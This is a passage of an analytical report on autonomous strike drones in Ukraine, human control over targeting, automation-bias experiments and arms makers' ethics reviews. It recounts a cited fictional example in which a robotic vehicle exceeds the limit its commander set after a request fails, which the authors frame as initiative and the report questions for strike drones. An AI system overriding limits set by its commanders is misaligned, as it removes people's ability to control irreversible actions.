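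In small swarms, software can also decide how to divide an attack among the drones. In September 2025, the Wall Street Journal's *AI-Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield* described Ukrainian units using software from the company Swarmer. A typical group had three drones, one for reconnaissance and two carrying bombs. Soldiers set the target area and gave the go-ahead, and the drones worked out between them which would strike and when. This is a much smaller operation than one person directing twenty drones. Human control depends more on whether the soldiers approved a strike on one object or on anything in the area than on which drone dropped its bomb first.

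The closest thing to an admission that someone has released drones to find their own targets came from a manufacturer. In New Scientist's *Ukrainian AI attack drones may be killing without human oversight*, David Hambling (2023) reported that the Ukrainian firm Saker said its Scout drones had carried out autonomous attacks on a small scale. If true, this would be "release into an area". But Saker had a product to promote, and its statement identified no particular strike that outsiders could examine.

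### Russian strike drones

Most of the evidence on Russian systems comes from their enemy, Ukraine. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency published an examination of the V2U, a Russian one-way drone used on the Sumy front. The agency reported that the V2U can search for and select targets by itself, and navigates by comparing camera images with stored pictures of the terrain. The processing runs on an Nvidia module inside the drone.

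The agency had physical drones to examine, which are better evidence than a brochure, but its claims still deserve suspicion because it belongs to a belligerent and uses such finds to press for tighter controls on electronics exports. An onboard computer shows that the drone could process images without a link, and recovered software might show which modes it had. Neither would show whether a Russian crew had picked out a vehicle before launch or which mode the crew had switched on. As with the Kargu-2, the V2U is probably capable of choosing a target, but nobody has publicly documented a particular strike in which it did.

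A comparison between weapons may reveal little about human control. The sergeant who spoke to DW considers the HX-2 superior to the Lancet, a Russian loitering munition with one motor at the back, because the HX-2's four forward-facing motors make it faster and more manoeuvrable. His comparison does not cover who selects the Lancet's target.

### The HX-2's conflicting record

At the start of 2026, Bloomberg and the German newspaper Die Welt reported that the HX-2 was performing badly in Ukraine. Interia GeekWeek's Polish article *Niemieckie drony HX-2 zawiodły. Ukraina zgłasza problemy z precyzją i kontrolą lotu* gives the main figures from both outlets and Helsing's reply. 24 Канал's *Секретний завод у Німеччині випускає ударні дрони зі штучним інтелектом для України* (2026) summarises a July New York Times report with a more favourable figure. The most recent claims are in Rozouvan's *Growing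 Ukrainian demand for Helsing's HX-2 LT amid Starlink concerns* (2026), an October report for the defence publisher Janes.

| Reported rate | What it counts | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | Drones that launched successfully | Bloomberg, relayed by Interia GeekWeek |
| 5 of 14 (36%) | Attempts that hit the target | Ukrainian military document seen by Die Welt, relayed by Interia GeekWeek |
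| About 70% | Successful combat missions | Helsing, relayed by 24 Канал |
| Close to 100% | Tests in Germany, Britain and Kenya | Helsing, relayed by Interia GeekWeek |
| 100% | Three weeks of trials in Portugal | Helsing, quoted by Rozouvan |

The figure of 5 in 14 is the most credible, because Ukraine's armed forces gave it to the German defence ministry and had no obvious reason to make a donated weapon look bad. But 14 attempts is a very small sample, and the underlying success rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 16 and 61 per cent. If the HX-2 succeeded 70 per cent of the time and each attempt were independent, five or fewer successes in 14 attempts would occur less than once in a hundred such series. The two figures therefore probably reflect different conditions, versions of the drone or ways of counting.

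A drone's reported success rate can vary widely depending on what is counted. In DW's account, the motor failed on the first launch attempt, the second launch led to an aborted mission, and a later mission hit a truck. That is one hit in at least three launch attempts, one in two missions, or one in one attack. A company could honestly report any of these rates, and Helsing has not publicly defined a mission or success for its 70 per cent figure.

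Helsing called the critical coverage a misunderstanding and said that Ukrainian units had ordered more than 1,000 additional drones. In the spring it told DW that the HX-2 had not yet flown at the front in sufficient numbers for a fundamental assessment. By October, an unnamed industry source was telling Rozouvan that Ukrainian forces had flown thousands of missions with the HX-2 since October 2025. The two statements are compatible if most of the flights came after the spring. Helsing has claimed to deliver several hundred drones a month, or thousands a year. But the number of missions comes from that one anonymous source. 24 Канал attributed the figure to sources in Ukraine's defence ministry, which makes it sound more official than it is. It also passed on a warning from the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express that the figures are hard to verify.

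HX-2 orders are also disputed. According to Fakti.bg's *German drones for Ukraine*, Bloomberg reported that Germany had suspended them, and neither the German nor the Ukrainian government answered DW's questions about this. Success on a test range doesn't resolve the dispute. The Portuguese trials were more useful than a test in calm conditions because they included moving targets and jammed satellite navigation, but nobody was shooting back. In *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year*, Höller (2026) reports that two German attack drones passed live-fire tests in November 2026, but those tests have the same limitation.

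Die Welt reported defects that may matter more for human control than the percentages, including unstable video, weak automatic target detection and an awkward touch control that forced operators into risky manoeuvres. Weak detection at least leaves more of the search to a person, but unstable video undermines the confirmation, because an operator may have to approve an attack without being able to see whether the truck has a red cross on its side.

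How well the HX-2's link resists jamming is also disputed. Black told DW that the HX-2, like most drones, is vulnerable to electronic warfare, whereas Helsing calls it immune. Rozouvan's industry source praised it for hitting targets near Donetsk, where Russia jams the Starlink satellite service that other drones depend on. Black and the source could both be right, since the HX-2 uses a different radio channel, whose characteristics are not public. The source added that avoiding Starlink gives the user "complete control". That control is over the connection, which no satellite company can then switch off, and it doesn't establish that someone approves each target.

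### Why a high hit rate may include the wrong targets

A hit rate measures how often a drone strikes the object it is aimed at. If the crew or the software has mistaken a farmer's truck for a military one, destroying it counts as a hit. So does a second strike on a wreck, which could happen with the HX-2 because, according to Black, it can't tell whether a target has already been destroyed.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 5 of every 100 attacks are aimed at the wrong object, and that wrong objects are as easy to hit as right ones. At a hit rate of 15 per cent, 100 launches produce about 14 right hits and 0.75 wrong ones. At 75 per cent, they produce about 71 right hits and 3.75 wrong ones. If *w* is the share of attacks aimed at the wrong object, then in both cases

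wrong hits ÷ right hits = *w* ÷ (1 − *w*).

Nobody can work out the share of mistakes from the hit rate, because the hit rate cancels out of the calculation. Better terminal guidance does not change how well targets are chosen. But each launch is now five times as likely to destroy something by mistake, so an army that launches as many drones as before will also destroy five times as many wrong objects.

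The Ukrainian outlet LB.ua reports that the HX-2 drone can hold an object autonomously with up to 99.9 per cent accuracy. Even if that is true in combat, the drone would hold a school bus as accurately as a fuel lorry, so the figure doesn't show whether the target was chosen correctly. Judging that would require knowing how many confirmed objects later turned out to be something else, which none of the public accounts of the HX-2 reports.

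### Why outsiders can seldom check who decided

Kallenborn told The Verge that a Kargu-2 used autonomously "will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually". In either mode, it flies towards a person or vehicle and explodes, as do the HX-2 and the V2U. Watts reached a similar conclusion about loitering munitions in general.

Intercepted radio traffic would be of limited help in establishing whether a person decided on the strike. One would expect silence in the last kilometre whether the operator had chosen the target before the link failed or the crew had released the drone to find its own. A live video signal doesn't prove that someone approved the strike, since a supervisor may have been watching an attack that would go ahead unless stopped. A drone controlled through a fibre-optic cable may emit no radio signal even while a pilot steers it all the way to the target.

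Wreckage can reveal the processor and sometimes the software, but a one-way drone destroys much of the evidence when it explodes. A drone's settings may also have changed since anyone last examined that model. In Libya, it was also hard to tell which weapon had caused the damage. Jack McDonald, a war studies lecturer interviewed by The Verge, noted that howitzers and long-range missiles were in use in the same fighting.

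The operator's side holds the records that could settle the matter: the mission settings, including what the drone does if it loses its link, and a log showing the image the operator saw, the time of approval and the time of impact. Armies have good reason to keep these records secret, since they would also show an enemy how to defeat the drone. Even if an army opened its logs, an inspector could examine only a sample because there would be so many. 24 Канал reports that Ukraine launched more than 10,000 American-made Hornet loitering munitions in the summer of 2026, or roughly 110 a day.

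## Does a person's approval amount to control?

Even if an army opened its logs and they showed an operator approving every strike, outsiders wouldn't know whether the operator could tell a tank from a tractor in the picture, had time to look properly, or would ever have refused. Campaigners and philosophers have argued for more than a decade about what an approval must involve to count as control. Psychologists and political scientists have begun to measure what people do when a machine advises them on whom to attack.

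### What makes human control "meaningful"

The British campaign group Article 36 (2016), which shares its name with the treaty article on weapons reviews, coined the phrase "meaningful human control". Its two premises are that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to use force without any human control, and that someone who presses a "fire" button in response to indications from a computer, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", isn't in control in any substantive sense. The group deliberately left the exact threshold open but named four elements: technology that is predictable, reliable and understandable; accurate information about the aim, the weapon and the surroundings; timely judgement, with a chance to intervene; and accountability.

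The full phrase is "meaningful human control over individual attacks", and "individual attacks" matters as much as "meaningful". The law requires people to judge each attack. One attack may hit several objects, but if a single "attack" can last all afternoon and cover a whole district, one approval covers everything the drones find there. Article 36 fears that autonomous weapons will broaden the concept of an attack in this way until the legal judgement means very little. A brigade could then truthfully report that a person had approved every attack, even though nobody had considered most of the vehicles it destroyed.

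The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more abstract account in 2018, with two conditions. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The second, tracing, requires that the system's actions lead back to at least one person who understands what it can do and accepts moral responsibility for it.

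Neither condition requires an operator to approve the strike. If a bus stops beside the tank during the drone's dive, the brigade has a reason to break off. A drone with no link and no software to detect buses can't respond to that reason, so it fails the tracking condition even though an operator approved the target a moment earlier. A drone without a live operator might meet both conditions in a place where nothing relevant can change during the flight. The conditions explain well how a strike can have a person's approval without being under human control, or the reverse. They are harder to use as a test, because nobody can measure how well a weapon responds to reasons, whereas an inspector can at least check what information an operator receives.

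In *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, Christian Enemark, a professor of international relations, gave a UK parliamentary committee a more practical list of conditions for meaningful control. He says control is meaningful if it covers the critical functions of selecting and attacking targets, people can exercise it in time, it doesn't involve excessive trust in the AI, it lets others fairly blame someone for wrongdoing, and it is part of the weapon's design. He adds that control is less meaningful when an operator can hand a critical function to the software by flicking a switch, because someone under pressure will be tempted to do so. This raises doubts about control over drones such as the HX-2, whose manufacturer could reportedly let the software decide but chooses not to.

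### From human control to human command

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose dropping the word "control". They argue that control implies constant supervision, which removes the speed that armies want from autonomy and depends on a communications link that the enemy will attack. They would instead treat the machine as a subordinate under mission command, in which a commander sets the purpose, the desired outcome and the limits, and subordinates work out how to proceed. Responsibility then rests on the unit's whole system of training, testing, orders and reporting, rather than on one operator's ability to understand and override the machine.

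Hepworth and colleagues use a fictional rescue as their worked example. A commander orders a robotic ground vehicle to take an unconscious soldier to a field hospital, and tells it to ask before any change of route that adds more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the best detour adds 7 per cent. The vehicle sends a request that doesn't get through, and takes the detour anyway. The commander approves the detour when the vehicle is already partway through it. Hepworth and colleagues present the vehicle's behaviour as the kind of initiative that a good human subordinate would show.

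Letting a drone weigh its limits against the purpose of its mission is probably acceptable when the task is to save a life and a mistake would waste only a few minutes. It would be alarming in a strike drone. Suppose a brigade has limited its drone to four square kilometres, the link is dead, and a vehicle matching the target description stands 100 metres outside that area. A drone that reasons from the commander's purpose might attack, and nobody can undo a strike. Once the link is lost, human control consists mostly of the limits that planners set before launch. If the drone may weigh those limits against the mission, they no longer replace supervision.

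"Command" could still work for strikes if the limits on target, area and time were absolute and the drone had discretion only within them. An earlier version of the idea, which Hepworth and colleagues trace to a 2023 paper by Devitt, comes closer to this. Modelled on the documents in which patients state in advance which treatments they accept, it would have people write down what an autonomous system may do in a range of situations. The 2026 version also lacks the mutual trust that mission command relies on. A commander can have confidence in a machine, as that version's proponents say, but the machine can't share the experience and beliefs that make a lieutenant's initiative tolerable.

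### When the machine disagrees

All these accounts assume that a person with the right information will use it. A post on the ICRC's law and policy blog (2018) doubted this, arguing that the usual requirements may be unachievable in practice, partly because of the limits of human cognition. Two well-known disasters show that people can trust a system too readily or wrongly reject its output. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) recounts how, in 2003, errors in the Patriot air defence system's automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people, in units that habitually went with the automated settings. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after its crew rejected the combat system's correct identification of the aircraft as civilian, according to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz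 and Samotin, 2026).

Researchers call the first failure automation bias and the second algorithm aversion. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments on automation bias in a simulated drone war. Participants saw eight grey images, one at a time for 0.65 seconds each, marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had carried. After a robot gave its opinion, they answered again and chose whether to fire a missile. The robot had told them that it could make mistakes, but not that it was agreeing or disagreeing at random.

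In the laboratory, 135 participants reversed their answers in 58.3 per cent of the cases in which the robot disagreed and about 1 per cent of those in which it agreed. Their first answers were right 72.1 per cent of the time, but accuracy fell to 53.8 per cent after a disagreement. In an online version with 423 people, participants reversed their answers in 67.3 per cent of disagreements, and accuracy fell from 65 to 41.3 per cent. Whether the robot looked human made little difference. Even with a plain machine that showed its answer in a text box, people reversed theirs in 65.1 per cent of disagreements.

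Some participants had reason to listen to the robot because they were unsure of their own answers. In the laboratory version, those who gave in had rated their confidence in their first answer at about 49 out of 100, against 66 for those who held firm. Nobody told them during the session how often they or the robot had been right. The task also differed from target identification because it tested memory of a symbol, and Holbrook and colleagues say that it wasn't meant to model military procedure and that they tested no trained personnel. The experiments do show how easily a machine's opinion sways people who can't check it, even when a simulation includes reminders that errors could kill children.

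### A little knowledge, and West Point

Experience with AI seems to affect how much people trust its advice, though more experience isn't always better. Horowitz and Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft identification task with advice from either an AI or a human analyst. People with the least background in AI were slightly inclined to distrust the algorithm. Automation bias was strongest among those who knew a little, and levelled off among those with the most background. Few participants were at the upper end of this range, with only 25 of the 9,000 answering both of the survey's factual questions about AI correctly.

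The two researchers saw no reason to expect that military personnel would perform such a task differently from the public. They and Laura Resnick Samotin have since tested that assumption by giving the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and comparing them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Each participant had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, using three features of its wings and tail. Participants then received advice from an AI or an analyst, described either as extensively tested or as still in testing, and could change their answer.

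In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to check the advice, the chance of switching to the AI's answer when it was wrong, as estimated by the statistical model, was 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public. Cadets also rightly paid attention to testing, changing their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for an untested one. Whether the adviser was a machine hardly mattered to them.

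These percentages probably understate the influence of bad advice. Kahn and colleagues say they selected rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant, but their count of 516 rounds for the cadets is almost exactly what one would expect if they had included every easier round with AI advice. Bad advice can only mislead someone whose first answer was right. In the practice rounds, the cadets were right 77 per cent of the time and the public 52 per cent, which is close to chance. If each group's first answers in the experiment were about as accurate as in practice, bad advice overturned roughly 11 per cent of the cadets' correct answers and 35 per cent of the public's.

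The same doubt applies to the finding that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of the counted rounds. A cadet who answered correctly, got the same answer from the AI and kept it may have been counted as rejecting the advice. The actions of the Vincennes crew show that people do reject correct information from machines, but this experiment is weak evidence of how often.

The cadets are the closest these experiments come to trained soldiers, but they aren't yet officers. They volunteered for a small course credit and took the test in 2025, whereas the public took it in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. So Kahn and colleagues can't prove that military education caused the difference between the groups. The design also leaves out errors of omission, in which the software fails to flag something and the person doesn't notice. A drone operator, for example, might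 miss an ambulance that the software hadn't marked.

Both experiments may overestimate how independently a drone operator judges a target, because participants committed themselves to an answer before they received the machine's. An operator usually sees the label "tank" at the same moment as the object, and so never forms an opinion without it.

### Seven wrong attacks, all approved

An illustrative calculation shows what an imperfect supervisor contributes. Suppose that software proposes 100 targets, of which 10 are wrong, and that the operator rejects 3 of those 10 and approves everything else. The brigade carries out 97 attacks, and 7 of them hit the wrong thing. In general,

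wrong attacks = proposals × share that are wrong × (1 − share of errors caught),

or here 100 × 0.1 × 0.7 = 7. A person approved each of the seven. The operator did some good, since there would have been ten wrong attacks without one, but "a human approves every strike" would be a true description of the drones that destroyed seven wrong targets.

Catching 3 of the 10 errors doesn't necessarily show judgement either. It depends on how many of the 90 correct proposals the operator also rejects.

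| Operator | Wrong targets rejected (of 10) | Right targets rejected (of 90) | Attacks approved | Wrong attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100 | 10 (10%) |
| Catches a few errors | 3 | 0 | 97 | 7 (7.2%) |
| Rejects 30% at random | 3 | 27 | 70 | 7 (10%) |
| Checks carefully | 8 | 9 | 83 | 2 (2.4%) |

An operator who rejects attacks at random can stop as many wrong ones as an operator who catches a few errors, but only by approving fewer attacks overall. The share of mistakes among the strikes that go ahead is the same as if nobody had reviewed them. To find out whether its operators reduce that share, an army needs to know how often they reject wrong targets and how often they reject correct ones. It can measure both rates only by testing operators on targets whose identity it already knows.

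More accurate software can make the operator worse at catching its errors. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Suppose the software improves until only 2 proposals in 100 are wrong, and the operator, who has come to trust it, catches only one error in ten. The result is 1.8 wrong attacks per 100 proposals, still far fewer than seven. But if the brigade responds by handling 500 proposals instead of 100, it makes nine wrong attacks, and its supervision has become close to a formality.

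### What an operator needs

An operator's working conditions affect the share of errors they catch. ICRAC's *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, from a committee of academics and others who campaign for limits on military robots, call for full awareness of the target area, the ability to notice and react to changes, active mental participation in the attack, and enough time to deliberate. These conditions are demanding, since most soldiers in any war have lacked "full" awareness. The experiments suggest which of the conditions matter most for someone watching a drone's video.

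Lack of time is the most obvious limit on a person's control. The West Point participants had at least seven seconds to compare three features of an aircraft, while in the earlier swarm calculation an operator had only six seconds to identify a target, assess its surroundings and apply the law. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* describes the likely result for a fighter pilot who supervises drones in combat. The AI supplies a list of targets that includes a mislabelled civilian aircraft, and the pilot misses the error in the rush. Enemark argues that people who can't keep up may feel they have no choice but to trust the machine. More training in scepticism would do little to help them.

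Extra time helps an operator little without other information to check the software's label against. Holbrook's participants had unlimited time but only their memory to rely on, and most deferred. Participants in the West Point task had a guide to the three features, and far fewer deferred. The studies differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, but the pattern makes sense. An operator who receives a small thermal image with a box marked "tank, 91 per cent" is looking at the same evidence that the software may have misclassified. A wider view, a second sensor, the original scout's report or a map of friendly units can reveal an error that isn't visible in the image. The score can't replace these checks, because it comes from the same software and doesn't by itself give the probability that the label is right.

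Training probably helps, but the evidence is mixed. The cadets did better than the public, and *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* begins its framework with the operator's thorough knowledge of the weapon. But a 2010 review by the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and teams as well as individuals, and that training or instructions can't prevent it. If people who know a little about AI trust it most, as the curve that Horowitz and Kahn found suggests, a short introductory course could lead operators to trust the software too much. Exercises in which the software makes realistic mistakes and operators afterwards learn what they missed seem more promising than lectures.

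What operators hear about the software may also affect how readily they accept its advice. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a 2026 review of research on human-AI teams, describes a drone-operator training scenario in which participants were more willing to accept advice from an AI that adhered to ethical principles. That is reasonable for ethical questions. But if an army tells its operators that the software has passed an ethical review, they may approve more of its recommendations, whether or not it is good at recognising tanks.

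Operators also need a workable way to refuse. If the drone can't land and its battery is running out, refusing means throwing away a weapon that comrades at the front are waiting for, and the operator becomes more likely to see the next object on the screen as a tank. The plan therefore has to give the drone something else to do, such as searching elsewhere or destroying itself over empty ground. Commanders can make refusal harder without touching the software, for example by asking operators to explain every rejection but no approvals. Kahn and colleagues note that if standing procedures require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with senior officers rather than with the bias of the person at the screen. Enemark describes a "green-light" arrangement that presumes against attacking whatever the AI recommends, which at least gives a hesitant operator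 the right default.

### The case for letting the machine decide

If people are so easily misled, perhaps they should supervise less. David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, makes a strong case for autonomous weapons in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*. He argues that they don't get hungry, tired or stressed, and don't take revenge. He also argues that automatic target recognition can reduce mistaken identity, and that an uncrewed aircraft can watch for longer before it attacks. Greater accuracy also allows smaller warheads. When he commanded the air operation over northern Iraq, for example, he had crews drop bombs without explosives on air defences that the Iraqi military had placed next to protected sites.

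The roboticist Ronald Arkin made a similar argument in 2009. His central claim, quoted in Sobotta's *AI in Warfare & Lethal Autonomy* (2026), is that future robots "may be able to perform better than humans" at telling whether a target is legitimate. A soldier who thinks he is about to die may shoot first, whereas a robot doesn't have to put its own survival first. Arkin also points to "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information into the story they already expect. The crew of the Vincennes did this, and a machine free to overrule them might have saved the airliner.

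This argument is serious, because the human record in war is poor and a civilian doesn't care whether a tired gunner or a bad algorithm made the mistake. But much of it is about what good software could do. Deptula's bombs without explosive show the value of precision, but people had picked those targets. He also argues that autonomous weapons can't be indiscriminate because by definition they "can select targets". That doesn't follow, since a drone that selects tractors is also selecting targets. His point about patience holds better for a large aircraft with hours of fuel than for a small, battery-powered one-way drone.

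Even if software recognised tanks better than soldiers do, that alone wouldn't be a reason for a person to stop checking it. In the calculation above, the software makes ten wrong attacks alone and seven with a mediocre supervisor. Removing the supervisor improves matters only if the supervisor blocks too many good attacks, takes too long, or can't be reached because of jamming. These are sometimes good military reasons, but they aren't evidence that the software complies better with the law.

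### Predictability, dignity and responsibility

Besides citing today's error rates, critics of machine decisions question how much a commander can foresee. Article 36 treats the loss of predictability that comes with larger areas and longer flights as a loss of human control. Enemark illustrates this with the Harpy, which attacks only radars and is limited in both time and area. It can still kill someone who walks up to the radar at the wrong moment, because it apparently can't detect them. A low average error rate doesn't help a commander judge a particular attack in a particular place. Defenders can answer that shells and cruise missiles also hit people who arrive too late to be seen. That is a good answer for short flights over empty ground but a poor one for long flights over roads.

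Dignity raises a different problem, which better recognition can't solve. Article 36 (2013) preferred "meaningful" to "sufficient" partly because the word evokes wider concerns about dignity. On this view, a decision to kill a person should involve someone who understands that the target is a person. Enemark argues similarly that software can detect a rifle-shaped object but doesn't exercise judgement about who is carrying it or why, and that it can't show mercy to an enemy soldier whom the rules would allow it to kill. Many people seem to share the intuition. In a 2021 Ipsos survey that Sobotta summarises, 66 per cent of those who opposed autonomous weapons said that machines shouldn't be allowed to kill, while 42 per cent worried about technical failures.

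Much ordinary warfare also fails the standard set by the dignity argument. A gunner who fires at map coordinates never considers the individuals who are there, and an operator who approves a strike after a few seconds looking at a grainy image of a vehicle hardly honours the dignity of its crew. The argument is therefore strongest against drones that target people by their appearance, and weaker against those that attack empty equipment. Anyone who relies on it should object to hurried approval as well as to the absence of approval.

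Responsibility is the issue most directly tied to the operator's click. Enemark insists that blame must be fair, so naming someone in advance isn't enough if that person couldn't understand the system or intervene. Hepworth and colleagues respond to claims of a "responsibility gap" by arguing that a chain of human decisions always leads to the deployment of such a weapon. They are right that people made those decisions, but each person may have decided only a small part, and none may have been able to prevent the strike. An operator with six seconds and no independent information is badly placed to carry the moral blame for a wrong target, whoever is legally liable. In this respect, a commander who openly releases a drone into a small, well-watched area may be more accountable than one who has a hurried operator approve the strike, because it is clear who made the decision.

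## What does a company's ethical review examine, and who decides?

Software companies make decisions that limit what a drone operator can do, sometimes years before the operator has six seconds to judge a target. Their engineers decide whether the drone can attack without confirmation, their designers decide what the operator's screen shows, and their managers decide which armies can buy the product. Several makers say they weigh the ethics of such decisions. States that have joined Additional Protocol I must carry out weapons reviews, but a company's ethical review is generally voluntary. The company chooses what to examine, who takes part and whether to share the result outside the company.

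### Four decisions that depend on one another

Suppose a company is considering a function that lets a strike drone attack a tank after its link to the operator has failed, without anyone having confirmed the target. The company could leave the function out, build it and lock it, or let the customer turn it on or off. If the drone can already find a vehicle, label it and dive at it, removing the confirmation step may take little extra engineering. Deciding not to build the function may then amount to locking it, and the reviewers have to decide who can unlock it.

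They also have to decide which states may buy the drone. A government's rise to power, conduct in war and likely future all matter. An anonymous defence founder told Sifted, a news site about European start-ups, that a contract can run for ten years, during which a country's politics or even its regime may change.

An acceptable customer might still misuse the drone, so a review should name the uses it excludes, such as attacks on individual people or searches over towns. Some companies write permitted uses into their contracts, but the same founder said that enforcing those terms can be close to impossible.

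Finally, the reviewers must decide what the operator must be able to see and stop. In Industriemagazin's *Politologe Sauer*, the German political scientist Frank Sauer says that people must know the situation, understand it well enough to foresee what the weapon will do, and be able to influence it if necessary. For a strike drone, the reviewers therefore have to ask how much of the target's surroundings the screen shows, how old the target report is, and how late a command to break off the attack still works.

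Reviewers who take these decisions one at a time can miss a bad combination. They might reasonably approve a swarm function for an army that plans to give each operator two drones, and later approve a second customer because it is a stable democracy. The second customer could then use the swarm function with twenty drones per operator, which nobody has reviewed.

### How Helsing chooses its customers

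Helsing says on its company page that it puts particular emphasis on deciding which democracies it works with and has "quantitative and qualitative guidelines" for judging potential customers. The page does not include the guidelines.

Helsing told Sifted that it screens the people and the business case behind each potential deal, and uses an independent democracy index as a starting point. It said that management decides on countries that are not clear-cut democracies. For "edge case" countries, the company seeks independent advice and involves as many employees as possible, but the founders make the final decision. Contrary Research, which analyses companies for investors, identifies the index as the Economist's Democracy Index and says it failed to deal with grey areas, including a country's moral standards during a conflict.

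The Economist's index scores countries on elections, civil liberties, how well the government functions and similar criteria. It has classed wartime Ukraine as a "hybrid regime", one band below the flawed democracies, so a strict cut-off would have excluded the country where Helsing's strike drones have been used in war. Helping a country resist an invasion is a good reason to depart from the ranking, but it means that the founders decide difficult cases by their own judgement rather than by the score. A high score is also weak evidence that an army picks its targets carefully. Meredith Veit, a researcher at the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, told Sifted that selling only to democracies isn't enough if a company leaves out humanitarian law.

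Other founders handle the problem differently. Michael Putz of the Austrian firm Blackshark, which builds 3D models for military and disaster-relief work, found that a rule about democracies "breaks down in practice", so an ethics council assesses each case. Agris Kipurs of the Latvian drone maker Origin Robotics will sell to anyone for whom he can get an export licence, because he thinks the foreign ministry understands geopolitics better than he does. Veit objects that export controls mostly reflect which countries are friends. Helsing's approach at least allows it to turn down a sale that its government would permit, but its ethics page describes no refusals or other past cases.

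### What staff can challenge

Helsing says on its HX-2 product page that all staff may contribute to its ethical decision process and "critically challenge" it on technology, deployment and customer nations. It also holds regular ethics workshops, in which employees practise assessing particular cases and try to think through hard ones before they arise. This preparation is useful, and the founder who spoke anonymously to Sifted also thought that a company should debate grey-area sales before the opportunity for one arises.

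A right to challenge a decision doesn't by itself let staff block it. Helsing doesn't say what happens after a challenge, including whether someone must answer in writing or whether work stops in the meantime. Faculty, a British AI company, gives its staff a narrower but firmer right. According to Sifted, they can opt out of defence work, and a manager estimated that dozens of its 400 employees might do so. Opting out spares employees from work they object to, but it needn't change the product, because a colleague can do the work instead.

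Helsing's employees probably have more influence than these formal rights suggest, because the company competes for scarce engineers. It reports that ethics comes up in nearly every job interview. Co-founder Gundbert Scherf told Der Spiegel that many employees come from outside the arms industry and want to be able to stand behind the products morally, according to dts Nachrichtenagentur's *Helsing drängt auf "rein europäische" Verteidigung der Ostflanke*. But people who object strongly to strike drones are unlikely to apply, so even a lively workshop can omit the most basic criticism.

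In the most substantial passage on its ethics page, Helsing says it has found that how well a person scrutinises AI depends strongly on cognitive load, fatigue, interface design and how reliable the AI seems. This agrees with much of the experimental evidence on automation bias, and with it Helsing concedes that putting a human in the loop is not enough. If workload matters, a review of the HX-2 should set a maximum number of drones or approvals per operator, but the ethics page gives no such limit.

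The one informal account of how reviews might work is a personal web page, *The designer's role in ethical AI*, whose writer claims to work at Helsing. It describes designers taking part in AI ethics reviews, recording the ethical reasons for their choices, and testing with operators how the software might mislead them. One example is an interface that shows a 72 per cent score and a 98 per cent score in the same style, so that operators can't tell which to doubt. A review ought to catch this kind of detail. But nobody has confirmed the account, and the writer introduces the practices as something to "push for", so they may be partly aspirational.

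### A promise that could change in a larger war

Simon Brünjes, who heads Helsing's land business, explained the company's limit on autonomy at a press day in July 2025. Resilience Media's *The Long Read* (2025) reports him saying that a human must sign off every attack. A drone that loses contact aborts the attack and returns to the last point where it had a connection, and a human then decides again. Helsing's product page does not include this rule for a lost link. As a reason for not letting the drone decide alone, Brünjes said he had seen targets near the front that were close to kindergartens and civilian traffic.

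Brünjes then said that a full-scale war with Russia or China would be "a different question". In his view, if the other side ignores these moral concerns, the West risks losing a war because it can't match the enemy's capabilities. Sifted's *Inside Helsing* (2025), which covers the same press day, similarly reports that Helsing is not using the HX-2's ability to act alone "right now".

Many soldiers would share this candid position, but it makes the promise much weaker than it looks on the product page, where a human stays in or on the loop for "all critical decisions", with no exception for a full-scale war. Germany and its allies are buying these drones for such a war. Helsing's team told the journalists that, according to a briefing it had received, the German army alone would use up to 2,000 autonomous systems a day in a full-scale war with Russia.

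Scherf was more absolute when he told Der Spiegel that Helsing doesn't build autonomous killing machines, that no machine makes a decision, and that the AI only automates reconnaissance. The last claim is hard to reconcile with a drone that steers itself into its target, or with Helsing's *Fact sheet* (2025) for the CA-1 Europa, a planned combat aircraft "engineered for fully autonomous operations". "Operations" might include flying but not choosing targets. The fact sheet doesn't specify this, but a published ethical review could.

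Customers may also come to want functions that go beyond Helsing's limit. Helsing has said that the limit matches what Western armed forces ask for, so it has not yet had to choose between the limit and a large order. Eckert (2026) reports in *Autonome Waffen* that the German armed forces' new AI concept distinguishes human control from human interaction. The defence ministry gave suppressive fire to rescue isolated soldiers as an example of force that could proceed without further human interaction. It declined to say which steps of an attack a person must always decide. If Germany asks for an HX-2 that attacks without a confirmation, somebody at Helsing will have to accept or refuse. The founders would decide which countries to supply, but Helsing's ethics page does not say who has the last word on functions.

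### What other makers promise

Quantum Systems, a German company best known for reconnaissance drones, set out its views as a client of Business Reporter, which produces sponsored articles. In Business Reporter's *Autonomy is not intelligence*, the company argues that AI should relieve people of information overload while final responsibility stays with humans. It says people supply context and ethical judgement "when needed", but does not say who decides when that is. Business Reporter's *The future of unmanned systems* (2026), which presents the argument of Vito Tomasi, the head of the company's British arm, calls for clear red lines, transparency standards and oversight. It names no red line that Quantum Systems has adopted and no outside body that checks it.

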